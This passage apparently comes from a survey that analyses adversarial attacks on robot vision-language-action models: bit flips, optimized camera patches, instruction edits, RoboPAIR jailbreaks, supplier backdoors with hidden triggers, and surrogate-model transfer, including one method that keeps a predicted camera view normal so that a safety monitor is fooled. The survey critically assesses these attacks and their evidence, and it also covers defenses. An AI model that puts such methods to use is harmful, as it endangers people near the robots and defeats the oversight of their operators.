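| Model and test | Success, no flips | Success, random flips | Success, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial suite | 88% | 80% (300 flips) | 0% (3 flips) |
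| π0, Object suite | 87% | 70% (100 flips) | 3% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, Spatial suite | 93% | 97% (300 flips) | 0% (300 flips) |
| π0.5, real arm | 70% | 80% (100 flips) | 0% (100 flips) |

On the Object suite, 100 random flips eliminated 5 of π0's 26 successes, while 100 chosen flips eliminated 25. Having the weights was not enough by itself, since flips chosen by magnitude, without gradients, left OpenVLA's success rate at its normal 90%.

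In the real-arm trials, the arm put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts normally, 16 of 20 with random flips and none of 20 with chosen flips. The result is impressive, but a collaborator produced it by changing the weights in software to the values that 100 flips would have given, without attacking the memory chips. The random flips were spread over the whole model and all eight bit positions, while 99 of the 100 chosen flips were in the layer that outputs the movement, and nearly all changed a weight by a large amount. Random large flips in that same layer would have been a better control. They might have done considerable damage too, in which case much of the attack's advantage came from knowing which layer to hit and less from the detailed ranking.

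An attacker who has chosen which bits to flip must also be able to flip them in hardware. Earlier hardware work on graphics memory produced eight flips across four memory banks, which is a large enough number for an attack on OpenVLA. But only some memory cells are vulnerable, and the right weights would have to be stored in them. Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone could produce the 100 to 300 flips that the flow-matching models require.

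Random flips also poorly represent a black-box attacker, who could flip some bits, watch the robot and try again. The experiment compares well-targeted flips with random ones, and it shows that the difference can be enormous when there are billions of bits to choose from and only a few matter.

### Why the worst case stays out of reach

Yan and colleagues describe white-box access as the way to evaluate a model's worst-case vulnerabilities, and the survey's ranking of the three attacker levels treats it similarly. Taken literally, the worst case is the greatest damage that any allowed patch, wording or set of flips could do. A gradient search finds one attack, so its result, like any published success rate, is a lower bound on that damage. Showing that no worse attack exists would require ruling out every other patch.

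Because the search follows the local slope, it can stop early at a patch that no small change improves, even though a completely different patch would do much more harm. Such a patch is a local optimum, and attackers often restart from new random patches to try to avoid getting stuck at one.

The choice of loss can also hide a weakness, as the bit-flip study shows. One natural loss measures the squared distance between the robot's normal movement and its movement after the flips. Before any flips, that distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and can't show which bits to flip first. With this loss, π0 still succeeded in 77% of rollouts after 1,000 flips, and a researcher who stopped there could have reported that it withstands 1,000 flips. With the same model and the same attacker knowledge, a second loss that rewarded larger movements brought success to zero with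 about 1,000 flips. A third loss, which pushed all the movements in one fixed direction, needed about 100.

Gao and colleagues tried to use bit flips to plant a backdoor triggered by a visual pattern, but the flips also ruined normal operation. This shows only that one search failed, and *FlipVLA* (2026) reports backdoors made through bit flips alone.

Defenses can also mislead the search by giving an attacker's software useless gradients without making the model much safer, which is called gradient masking. For example, a defense might round the pixel values, so that tiny changes have no effect and the calculated slope is zero almost everywhere, or add randomness, so that the slope points in a different direction each time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses for image classifiers and found that seven relied on effects like these. They broke six of the seven completely and the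 other partially. When a step had no useful slope, one of their methods ran the real defense forwards and used a smooth approximation of that step when working backwards. The averages over bins in the VLA attacks serve a similar purpose.

A defense therefore has to be tested against an attack designed for it. When Gao and colleagues protected some of OpenVLA's weights, they searched the rest again for the best bits to flip. Protecting the output layer didn't help in one version of the model, because the new search found other bits and still needed only three flips. Protecting a single early layer, which holds 3.1% of the weights, let the standard version still succeed in 60% of rollouts after 100 flips. If they had reused the old flips, both defenses might have looked better than they were.

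### When a black-box method wins

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report a black-box method that did more damage than white-box ones. The victims were image-based networks, smaller than VLAs, that had learned by trial and error to control simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, or to play Atari games. The attacker slightly alters every image to keep the victim's total reward low.

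| Task | Reward, no attack | Best white-box attack | SEBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Atari Freeway | 34 | 6 | 10 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | −21 | 3 |
| Atari Alien | 8,858 | 443 | 982 |

SEBA clearly won on four of the five simulated bodies and essentially tied on the fifth. It lost on all three Atari games to PA-AD, a white-box method that learns which changes will do the most harm over a whole game.

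The mixed result suggests that the goal of the search mattered more than access to the weights. Several of the white-box methods attack one image at a time. SEBA trains a separate network to predict how much reward the victim will collect from each situation onwards, then uses that network's gradients to train an image generator. A change that seems minor now but makes the cheetah fall two seconds later therefore counts as a good attack. PA-AD also plans ahead, but it was designed for victims that receive a short list of numbers. For the simulated bodies, Tairan Huang and colleagues had to adapt it to images with about 20,000 values, and it did poorly there.

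SEBA also had an unusual amount of feedback for a black-box attack. It received the reward after each step, and its training used 800,000 queries to the victim for the simulated bodies. A robot making six decisions a second would need about 37 hours to answer that many. An attacker with the weights could also have run SEBA, so its success shows that the white-box attacks in the comparison had not found the worst case. The patch method by Han and colleagues allows a more even comparison because it can run with gradients or with queries alone.

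### How an attacker gets the weights

The 2024 patch attacks, *FreezeVLA* and the simulated bit-flip attacks all used publicly released models. Critics call white-box attacks unrealistic because companies don't share their weights with outsiders, but that objection doesn't apply to these models.

Published weights may perform too poorly for a working robot to use them unchanged. When Gao and colleagues ran the original OpenVLA on a simulated Google robot, it picked up a can in only 21% of attempts and moved one object near another in 58%. Anyone who wanted a dependable robot would probably train the model further on their own tasks. Unless they published the new weights, an attacker would have only the original model, and an attack developed on it would need to transfer to the robot's version.

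An insider could copy the final weights directly, which may be rare but requires no skill in model theft. An insider who can also change the weights has better options than a patch.

Outsiders can try to steal the model. In the most studied approach, the attacker sends it many queries and trains a new model to imitate the answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, gathered 97 papers that propose ways of copying a model's behavior, nearly half of them aimed at image classifiers. The copy has its own weights, so it does not give the attacker white-box access to the original. Its fidelity is the share of test inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original, but even a copy with 95% fidelity can have different gradients. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore treat whether attacks transfer from the copy to the original as a separate measurement.

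An attacker may be able to recover a model's exact architecture or weights through side channels, by measuring a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. This would presumably be much harder for a VLA with billions of weights than for a small network. But an attacker who buys a robot that runs its model on board can take it apart in private and measure the chip, which isn't possible when the model runs only on the maker's servers.

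### The supplier who trained the model

A robot company can also unknowingly give an outsider full access by buying a model from them. A team at Binghamton University demonstrated this danger with MuTRAP, a backdoor attack on LLM planners presented at a robotics conference in 2026. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, the team prepared a planner so that a certain word in the user's instruction would activate the attack. A wheeled robot with an arm was then asked to cut a piece of plastic fruit. It mimed cutting the fruit when the request didn't include the word, but mimed cutting a model hand when it did.

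According to Popular Science, the normal plan had six steps, and the attack replaced only the last. The robot still found the fruit, put it on the board and picked up the toy knife, so someone watching would have had little warning. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on a physical robot, but neither account gives a success rate.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one from a third party with more computing power or more experience in settings such as kitchens or warehouses. He said the attacker needs to know the application and the model's architecture. A malicious supplier has much more than this partial knowledge, because it produced the model's weights. It can also put a weakness in the model itself, whereas a patch attacker has to find one in the finished model.

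The same danger applies to VLAs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot audit the pipelines that supply their VLAs, and *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) considers backdoors especially practical when a company outsources training. *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues) developed a backdoor for flow-matching VLAs, the kind that took the most bit flips to disable, so resistance to one white-box attack is evidently little assurance of resistance to another.

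Tests on real arms suggest that a backdoored model can be hard to spot through ordinary use. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the altered models performed normal tasks in up to 10 of 10 attempts. When the trigger, an everyday workshop object, appeared, they carried out the attacker's movement, such as dropping a screw, in up to 10 of 10. These are the best results from small sets of trials, so the typical rate may be lower. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90% on five VLAs and five real-world tasks, without harming normal performance. Its trigger is the arm's starting position, so a buyer who inspected every picture and instruction would find nothing unusual. The attacker still needs the arm to start in that position, which may require access to the robot or waiting for it to happen.

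## Black-box attacks by repeated queries

An attacker without access to the model's weights can still send a robot inputs and observe how it responds. Huang and colleagues consider these attacks often weaker because they rely on extensive trial and error. The number of attempts depends on what the attacker changes and how they choose the next attempt. An attacker who alters camera images can make thousands of random changes and use the outcomes to estimate a gradient, while one who alters instructions can have a language model propose a wording and revise it based on the outcome. One recent patch attack used more than 200,000 queries, but a well-known jailbreak for robots ran for at most ten rounds.

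### Estimating a gradient from random changes

A black-box attacker can approximate the gradient by making K copies of the current patch, changing each copy at random and sending them all to the model. Han and colleagues combine the results as follows:

estimated gradient = c × (1/K) × Σ (Lₖ − b) × εₖ

Here εₖ is the random change to copy k, with one entry for every number the attacker can adjust. Lₖ is the loss for that copy, which is lower when the robot's movement is closer to the one the attacker wants. The baseline b is a typical loss, such as the average over all the copies, and c is a scale factor that depends on the size of the changes. The attacker then moves the patch a small step against the estimated gradient and starts again.

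In an invented example, a patch has only two numbers, the baseline loss is 10, and c is 1. Raising both numbers by 1 gives a loss of 9.9. Lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1 gives 10.1. The two terms in the sum are (−0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, +0.1), and their average is (−0.1, 0). The attacker correctly concludes that raising the first number helps and that changing the second makes no difference.

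Without the baseline, the same two results would average to (−0.1, 10), and the estimate would almost entirely reflect the second number, which has no effect. This error would cancel out with enough copies, because the random changes average to zero, but that would take far more queries.

This calculation needs only the changes and the losses, so it works even when part of the system has no useful slope. It estimates the slope of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over many patches close to the current one. That average changes gradually even where the robot's output jumps from one movement bin to the next. A defense that rounds pixel values could therefore mislead a simple white-box attack without stopping this one.

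### Why the noise makes it expensive

In the two-number example, the attacker was lucky with the changes. If the second copy had lowered both numbers, both terms would have been (−0.1, −0.1), and the second number would have seemed as useful as the first. Each query returns only one loss, and the attacker has to divide the credit for it among all the numbers that changed.

The problem grows with the size of the patch. Suppose the changes follow a normal distribution and the loss slopes evenly over their range. For a patch with d numbers, the expected squared length of the error is then

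(d + 1)/K × the squared length of the true gradient

A patch covering 5% of OpenVLA's input image has about 7,500 pixel values. If a black-box attacker estimates the gradient for these values from 2,048 queries, the error is nearly twice as large as the gradient. With 128 queries, it is almost eight times as large. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient for a given image from one forward and one backward pass.

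An attacker can make progress with poor estimates because some of the errors cancel over many steps. They can also reduce the number of things to adjust. DURA, a method by Han and colleagues, does this by changing the compressed code that an image generator turns into a picture, instead of changing pixels directly. It adds noise to the code of an ordinary image, then removes the noise in stages, adjusting the code at each stage towards a patch that produces the chosen movement. It also keeps pulling the code back towards the original image so that the patch still looks natural.

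### DURA with and without gradients

DURA offers an unusually close comparison between white-box and black-box attackers because both versions use the same image generator and the same search. The white-box version calculates the gradient, and the black-box version estimates it. The other difference is that the white-box loss uses the probabilities the model assigns to different movements, while the black-box loss uses only the movement the model chooses.

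Han and colleagues tested the patches on OpenVLA in simulated LIBERO tasks. They compared DURA with an older query-based method adapted from a targeted patch attack by Taowen Wang's group. The older method had the same number of queries as DURA but searched over pixels.

| Patch | Average failure rate | Success rate corrected for harmless patch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | n/a |
| Older method, queries only | 42.3% | 5% |
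| DURA, queries only | 86.0% | 77% |
| DURA, gradients | 100% | 100% |

Correcting for failures that a harmless patch would have caused anyway widens the gap between the two versions of DURA from 14 points to 23. The older method barely beat the harmless patch, which shows that a large query budget doesn't guarantee an effective attack.

The averages hide large differences between the four suites:

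| LIBERO suite | Failure, harmless patch | Failure, DURA with queries | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 38% | 96% | 94% |
| Goal | 26% | 68% | 57% |
| Long | 67% | 80% | 39% |

DURA does not appear to work better on the Long suite than on the Goal suite once the results are corrected for how often the robot fails long tasks with a harmless patch. The Long result is also the least certain. If each condition had 100 rollouts, as in Han and colleagues' measurements of control over the arm, a 13-point difference would be only about two standard errors.

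Access to gradients also gave the attacker more control. Han and colleagues measured the share of the robot's steps that matched the movement they had chosen, such as staying still. The average was 82% with gradients, 67% with queries and 25% without a patch. They conclude that the robot froze because the patch was optimized, not merely because a patch was present. The comparison doesn't quite support that, because it doesn't include a harmless patch as a control, and a robot that was merely confused by a patch might also stop more often.

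On π0-FAST, a VLA that predicts several movements at a time, both versions of DURA caused failure in 100% of rollouts, compared with 21% for a harmless patch. The older targeted attack caused failure in 58%, even with full access to the gradients. DURA's black-box version therefore beat an attack that had the model's weights but a worse search, as SEBA did on some simulated bodies. Gradients may still have helped DURA reach 100% with far less work, which the equal scores would not show.

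### The "Physical" column and the real arm

Han and colleagues report a second set of OpenVLA results under the heading "Physical," in which DURA without gradients caused an average failure rate of 79.3%. These results also came from simulated rollouts. "Physical" refers to the model on which they computed the patches, a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world recordings from the BridgeData V2 dataset. They then tested the patches on the versions trained for LIBERO.

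The corrected success rate in this test is 66%, while the older query-based method did no better than a harmless patch. This test is harder than the other in one way, because the attacker queries one version of the model and attacks another. But it leaves out the effects of printing, lighting and a camera.

The real-world test used a Franka arm that had to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm completed the task without the patch but stopped when the researchers put a printed patch in view of its camera. It resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they put it back. They also report making the arm move forward when it should not have.

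Switching the effect on and off is good evidence that the patch caused it, at least in that scene. However, Han and colleagues give no success rate for the arm and don't say whether gradients or queries produced the printed patch. The demonstration therefore can't show how reliably a black-box attacker could stop a real robot.

### What 204,800 queries would take

DURA's black-box version used 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or 204,800 queries. These would take about 5.7 hours at ten model calls a second, or 9.5 hours at OpenVLA's usual six decisions a second. If every query required a 30-second rollout on a physical robot, the search would take 71 days of continuous running, not counting the time to reset the bowl and the drawer.

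These figures treat a query as one model call, which probably understates the number of calls an attacker needs. DURA pastes each candidate patch into a batch of camera frames and averages the loss, so that the patch will work in more than one scene. Han and colleagues count candidates in their query budget, and they mention a batch size of 16 for their timing tests. If the main experiments used the same size, the search needed about 3.3 million model calls, which would take 3.8 days at ten a second. An attacker could shorten this by running calls in parallel. At a hypothetical price of one cent per image, the total cost would rise from about $2,000 to about $33,000.

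The 71-day figure would not grow in the same way, because a 30-second rollout already contains about 180 frames. But those frames would all come from one attempt at one task, while DURA's batches mix frames from several rollouts.

Attacks with fewer queries also do some damage. When Han and colleagues varied the number of queries per update, DURA's failure rate rose from 49% with 128 queries to 100% with 2,048, while the older method's stayed between 40% and 48%. In their main results, DURA's failure rate averages 86% but reaches 100% on the Spatial suite, so they may have run this test only on that suite. If so, 12,800 queries gave a corrected success rate of about 30%, and another 192,000 raised it to 100%.

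The kind of access matters more than the number of queries. DURA requires the attacker to submit any image and read the exact movement. A customer of a company that hosts the model might be able to do this, and so might someone who buys the same robot and finds a way to feed images to it. A bystander can't, so they would have to show each candidate patch to the robot's camera, perhaps on a tablet, and estimate the loss from how the arm moved.

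Yan and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical, efficient and realistic threat to deployed VLAs. Their black-box attacker sees the model's outputs, which may include exact movements or numerical scores. Many outsiders would not have access to these outputs. DURA is evidence that an attacker with this access can be dangerous, but it doesn't support calling the attack efficient.

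An attack that must adapt while the robot works demands even more of the attacker. *BadWAM* (2026) targets world-action models, which predict both the robot's next movements and what its cameras will see. Each time the robot plans, the attacker tests small random changes to the current image, estimates which direction of change does the most harm, and sends the robot the most effective altered image found within the query budget. In one version, the attacker also tries to keep the predicted camera view looking normal while disrupting the movement, which could deceive a safety monitor that checks only the prediction.

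*BadWAM* can tailor the change to each moment, so it does not need a patch that works everywhere. But the attacker must control the camera data and finish all the queries before the robot needs its next plan.

### Training a language model to edit instructions

Random changes work well on images, where an attacker can slightly alter thousands of pixel values, but most random changes to an instruction of only a few words produce gibberish. A language model can better guess which edits are worth trying.

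Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, trained a small language model to edit the instructions of VLAs. Each training attempt has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task with the original instruction.
2. The attacking model chooses where to edit the instruction and applies changes to characters, words or whole clauses, within a fixed limit.
3. The robot attempts the task again with the edited instruction.
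4. The attacking model receives a score for the harm the edit caused, minus a penalty for using many edits.

The researchers run several attempts at the same task and adjust the attacking model to make the higher-scoring choices more likely, without ever using the VLA's gradients. Before this stage, they give the attacking model example edits produced by GPT-5 mini. A version trained without these examples reduced π0.5's success rate by only 9 percentage points, about half as much as the full method.

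The attacker trained only on rollouts of π0.5, using seven tasks from each LIBERO suite, and was tested on the other three. Across six VLAs, the average task success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%. The corrected attack success rate is 22%, much lower than DURA's, though the two attacks targeted different models through different inputs. Attackers trained separately for two other goals made the robots take 55% more steps and commit 33% more violations, such as collisions and excessive force.

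The edits cut average success from 100% to 51% on the Goal suite, but by only 9 points on each of the Spatial and Object suites. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of planning the Goal tasks require. Another likely reason is that the Goal tasks use the same objects for different purposes, so the robot can infer little about its task from the picture alone. When a robot can infer the task from the scene, it may succeed without relying much on the words.

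Most of SABER's trial and error takes place during training. Afterwards, the attacker can edit a new instruction without querying the robot. On five VLAs that were not used in training, its edits lowered success by an average of 21 points, slightly more than the 17 points on π0.5, which it had queried during training. Only the π0.5 result therefore tests querying the victim model, since the others depend on the edits transferring to new models.

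The evidence that training made SABER's attacks more effective is modest. Each VLA completed 60 test rollouts, and π0.5's successes fell from 58 to 48. SABER reduced success by 16.7 points, while an untrained GPT-5 mini with the same editing tools reduced it by 14.5, a difference of about one rollout. The clearer benefit was smaller edits. Averaged over the three goals, SABER changed 76 characters per instruction and GPT-5 mini changed 169.

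The comparison also doesn't include random edits of the same length, which would show how much of the damage came from choosing edits well. The penalty for editing doesn't measure whether the meaning has changed. When the goal was to make the robot fail, SABER changed about 13 characters on average, which is enough to replace the name of an object. All the tests were in simulation.

### Searching for one particular outcome

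Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the attacker a harder problem. The edited instruction must still read as the original command and can't mention the attacker's goal, but it must make the robot do a specific different task, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove.

The attacker guides the search by querying the victim model. Using a saved camera image, the attacker checks how the model would move the robot under the original instruction and under a plain instruction for the attacker's goal. A candidate wording scores well if it makes the model's output resemble the movement for the attacker's goal. The robot doesn't have to move during the search.

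Scoring on saved images isn't enough, though, because a wording that starts the arm towards the plate may lead it into a position where the same wording no longer works. So after scoring the candidates, the attacker runs the best few as full rollouts, adds the images from those rollouts to the collection and scores the next batch on them too.

This combination greatly reduces how long the robot has to move. The search runs at most eight rounds of 16 rollouts before it shortens a successful wording. At 30 seconds each, those 128 rollouts would take just over an hour. But scoring up to 512 candidates on up to 512 saved images in each of eight rounds could take more than two million queries, though the actual number should be lower because the search discards unsuitable wordings and stops when it succeeds. Puthumanaillam and colleagues count each combination of wording, image and sampled movement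 as a separate query, so their totals are not in the same unit as DURA's.

The attack succeeded 83% to 98% of the time on nine VLAs, including 92% on OpenVLA. A typical successful attack changed about three or four characters. These rates cover only tasks where the robot succeeded with the original instruction and could also reach the attacker's goal when asked directly. This excludes most failures that would have happened without the attack, but it also excludes tasks where the robot might be too clumsy to do what the attacker wants. OpenVLA reached the attacker's goal in 69% of cases when asked directly, so the attack on it could succeed in at most about two-thirds of all cases.

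These results are not purely black-box. The search can work from queries alone, but it could also use gradients to suggest edits when a model made them available, and the main success rates don't separate the two. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming query access may overstate what an attacker could do to a locked-down robot.

The search was repeated on a real SO-100 arm with three VLAs, using fewer rollouts because someone had to reset the objects between attempts. An operator stood by to stop unsafe movements. The attacks again redirected the arm, so physical trial and error is feasible when a guided search leaves only a few candidates to test. However, the attacker had a robot to practice on and full control over its inputs.

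A defender can also make the search much less likely to succeed. On π0.5 in the Goal suite, correcting the spelling of each instruction before it reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 32%. Replacing each instruction with the nearest command on an approved list cut it to 7%, while preserving 94% of the robot's normal success. An approved list is a sensible defense for a robot with a few dozen jobs, though it gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive in robots.

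### PAIR and RoboPAIR

RoboPAIR, the best-known trial-and-error attack on robots, uses very few queries. Robey and colleagues adapted it in 2024 from PAIR, a method for jailbreaking chatbots.

In PAIR, one language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, and the target model responds. Another language model, the judge, rates the response from 1 for harmless to 10 for a full jailbreak. The attacker reads the response and the score, then tries a new prompt. The process ends when the score passes a chosen threshold or the rounds run out. The attacker learns much more from each round than it would from the score alone, because a refusal in ordinary language often suggests what to change.

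To make the target produce commands the robot can carry out, RoboPAIR gives the attacker a description of the robot's programming interface and examples of harmful actions, and tells the judge to look for executable code. It also adds another language model that checks whether the functions in the response exist on that robot. The search stops early only if the scores from the judge and this added model both reach the required level. Otherwise, the researchers use the highest-scoring prompt from ten rounds.

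They tried seven harmful actions on each robot, five times each:

| Method | Dolphins (white-box) | Jackal (gray-box) | Go2 (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| Fixed template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| Fixed follow-up after a refusal | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR took "just days" to reach a 100% success rate on all three systems. On Dolphins, its first prompt usually worked.

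The two fixed methods involve no search, and an attacker can prepare them without studying the robot's responses in detail. Yet the follow-up method succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts, only four fewer than RoboPAIR. Robey and colleagues ask whether automated search is necessary against robots this easy to fool. On these robots, black-box attacks were effective and did not need extensive trial and error.

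That conclusion may not apply to newer robots. The Jackal used GPT-4o and the Go2 apparently used GPT-3.5, so the tests are poor evidence of how well later models resist these attacks. The tests also covered only seven kinds of action per robot, and the five attempts at each action are not independent.

### Why these results cannot rank the attackers

Robey and colleagues' table does not show how much knowledge helps an attacker, even though they tested one robot at each level of knowledge. RoboPAIR did equally well at all three levels, and PAIR did best with black-box access and worst with gray-box access, but neither result can be attributed to the attacker's knowledge.

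An attack on Dolphins, a driving model that receives a video clip and describes a plan, succeeded when the model wrote a dangerous plan. An attack on the Go2, a robot dog, succeeded only when the robot physically carried out the action. The Jackal and the Go2 were tested on the same seven harmful actions, while Dolphins had its own list. PAIR scored low on the Jackal partly because it misused the robot's programming interface, which reflects how poorly a chatbot attack suits that machine. All five of its successes on the Jackal involved covert surveillance.

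The attacks also didn't use the knowledge their labels imply. Dolphins' weights were public, but PAIR and RoboPAIR sent the model text and read its replies, as a black-box attacker would. A white-box attack would have used the gradients to search for a jailbreak.

The Go2 attack was no longer black-box when the search began, because Robey and colleagues had already recovered the robot's system prompt. They also ran the search offline, against a stand-in for the robot dog's planner. If each attempt had taken ten rounds of speech, the robot would have had more chances to misunderstand them, and anyone nearby would have had more time to notice.

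A fair ranking would require giving the same attacker progressively more information while keeping the robot and the harmful actions the same. The comparison of PAIR and RoboPAIR on the Go2 comes closest to this. The count rose from 17 with PAIR to 35 with RoboPAIR, which adds knowledge of the robot's functions. But RoboPAIR also adds examples and a checker, so the increase reflects the combined effect of all three additions.

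## Attacks built on substitute models

SABER's edited instructions did about as much harm to five VLAs that the attacker had never queried as to the one used for training. An attacker can avoid querying the victim model at all by building the attack on a surrogate model, which they own, and then using the finished attack unchanged on the robot. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

The attacker has full access to the surrogate, so they can use gradients to search for a patch, as in a white-box attack. A downloaded copy of OpenVLA and a graphics card may be enough. The robot's owner sees no strange queries, because the attacker sends nothing to the robot before showing it the patch. But the attacker also gets no feedback from the robot, and can only guess from the surrogate how well the patch will work.

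### Why weaknesses carry over

Two networks with different weights can still respond to the same features of an image. Any VLA that puts bowls in drawers has to pick out the bowl, the drawer and the gripper, and many VLAs learn from the same public recordings. *When Robots Obey the Patch* measures this overlap by running the same images through a surrogate and a victim, then fitting a single linear map from the surrogate's visual features to the victim's. The map accounted for about 65% of the variation in the victim's features.

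They use this overlap to derive a lower bound on the patch's effect. If the patch moves the surrogate's features by Δz and the victim's by Δg, then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ × ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and ε limits how much the features that the map doesn't explain can offset the scaled change. For example, if σ is 0.5, ε is 2 and the patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 units, the victim's features must move by at least 3 units. The attacker can't see Δg but can make Δz as large as possible.

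The bound may be very weak in practice. σ depends on the direction in which the two models agree least, so it could be close to zero even when they agree well overall. A patch that pushes in a direction where the models agree closely can do much better than the bound. Even then, moving the victim's features doesn't guarantee that the robot fails.

Differences in action format can stop an attack from transferring. A patch designed to disturb OpenVLA's 256 movement bins has no bins to target in a model that outputs continuous movements. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could not use UniVLA, which has a different action format, as a surrogate for the older attacks because those attacks depend on OpenVLA's bins. Differences in architecture also matter because they change which internal features drive the movement.

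Camera position is a simpler obstacle. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a flat patch on a simulated gripper with a camera on its wrist. The patch drew the gripper towards itself in 73% of attempts when the camera faced it almost directly, but in only 11% when the camera saw it almost edge-on.

### Disturbing shared visual features

UPA-RFAS, the method in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, produces a patch meant mainly to push the surrogate's visual features far from their normal values, in a direction that stays consistent across many images. The patch is also meant to draw the model's attention away from the instruction and toward itself, and to have features that resemble general words for actions and directions. During the search, the method adds faint changes to the image that weaken the patch's effect, which favors patterns that still work despite such changes.

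The surrogates were two versions of OpenVLA, one trained on LIBERO's Long suite and the other on real-world recordings. The victim models were OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, and π0, which has a different backbone, training data and way of producing movements. The table shows the robot's average success rate in simulation.

| Victim | No patch | Patch from simulated data | Patch from real-world data |
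|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The researchers call the OpenVLA results white-box, but they tested the patch on the exact model used to compute it only in the Long suite with simulated data. Random noise does little to OpenVLA, so the optimized patch clearly caused most of the damage in those results. The transfer results have no random-noise control. With the unpatched scene as the baseline instead, the corrected attack success rates for the patch from simulated data are 94% and 55% on the two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT, and 7% on π0. The attack transferred well to models related to the surrogate but hardly at all to π0, which has a different design.

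The attack depended mostly on the visual features. When the search left them out, the robot's success rate with the separate OpenVLA-OFT models rose from 61.5% to 85.8% in the test with real-world data. Leaving out the attention part or the text part changed the rate by one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance with 400 rollouts. When the text part used only action words or only direction words, the rate rose to 71% and 75% respectively, so the attack was weaker than with no text part.

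An attacker can partly make up for poor transfer with a larger patch. Doubling the patch's area from 5% to 10% of the image cut the robot's success rate from 61.5% to 20.8%, though a larger patch is easier to notice. The researchers also tried the attack on a real robot, which failed three tasks in all three repetitions, but the test was too small to give a reliable failure rate.

### Giving the robot a false arm

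Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation for why some of the patches by Taowen Wang's group look like robot joints. A VLA has to find its arm in the image before it can work out how to reach the bowl, whatever format its movements take. If the model mistakes the patch for its arm, it will plan from the wrong starting point.

VLA-Hijack weakens the surrogate model's response to the real robot arm while making the patch's features resemble those of an arm. It alternates between matching the patch to words such as "robot" and matching it to the arm's appearance in the camera image. The surrogate was the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial suite. The target models were the other three OpenVLA versions and four versions each of UniVLA and CronusVLA. CronusVLA uses several camera frames and produces continuous movements.

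The table shows average failure rates, with 500 rollouts for each version:

| Victim | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best older patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, surrogate | 26.8% | 66.2% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA, other three versions | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| UniVLA | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

Across all 11 unseen victims, VLA-Hijack caused failure in 61.6% of rollouts, compared with 15.1% for random noise. The corrected rate averages 55% but varies by model: nearly 100% for the surrogate's sister models, 72% for UniVLA and 13% for CronusVLA. Among the UniVLA versions, the raw failure rate ranged from 25% on the Goal suite to 100% on the Object suite.

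The older patch was just as strong on the surrogate, but its white-box result of 100% did not predict its weak effect on UniVLA. VLA-Hijack also remained effective when the training pictures changed. When Fu and colleagues computed the patch from real-world recordings, the average failure rate across 12 simulated victims was 63.7%, compared with 18% to 21% for the older patches.

The false-arm explanation is plausible but not settled. A picture of an arm had little effect on UniVLA and almost none on CronusVLA, though it should work on both if every VLA locates its own arm in the image. Fu and colleagues argue that the real arm still dominates unless the attack suppresses it, and removing the suppression ruined transfer to UniVLA. But the suppression step pushes features away from normal across the whole image, with extra weight where the model's attention is highest. This resembles the main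 part of UPA-RFAS, so general disruption could explain much of the success. Removing the false-arm features also weakened the attack, so they probably contribute something. All these tests were in simulation.

### A patch under the object

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place a 25-centimeter square patch under the object the robot has to pick up. Their substitute model is FastWAM, a world-action model. They search for a patch pattern that changes the network's last internal values before it turns them into a movement, without aiming for a particular wrong movement. The search also calculates how the patch will look from both a fixed camera and a wrist camera, including when the arm or another object hides part of it.

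They made two variants. The RMS variant measures the size of the change in those internal values, while the cosine variant measures only the change in their direction. Each success rate below comes from 400 simulated rollouts:

| Model | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, surrogate | 95.50% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
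| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
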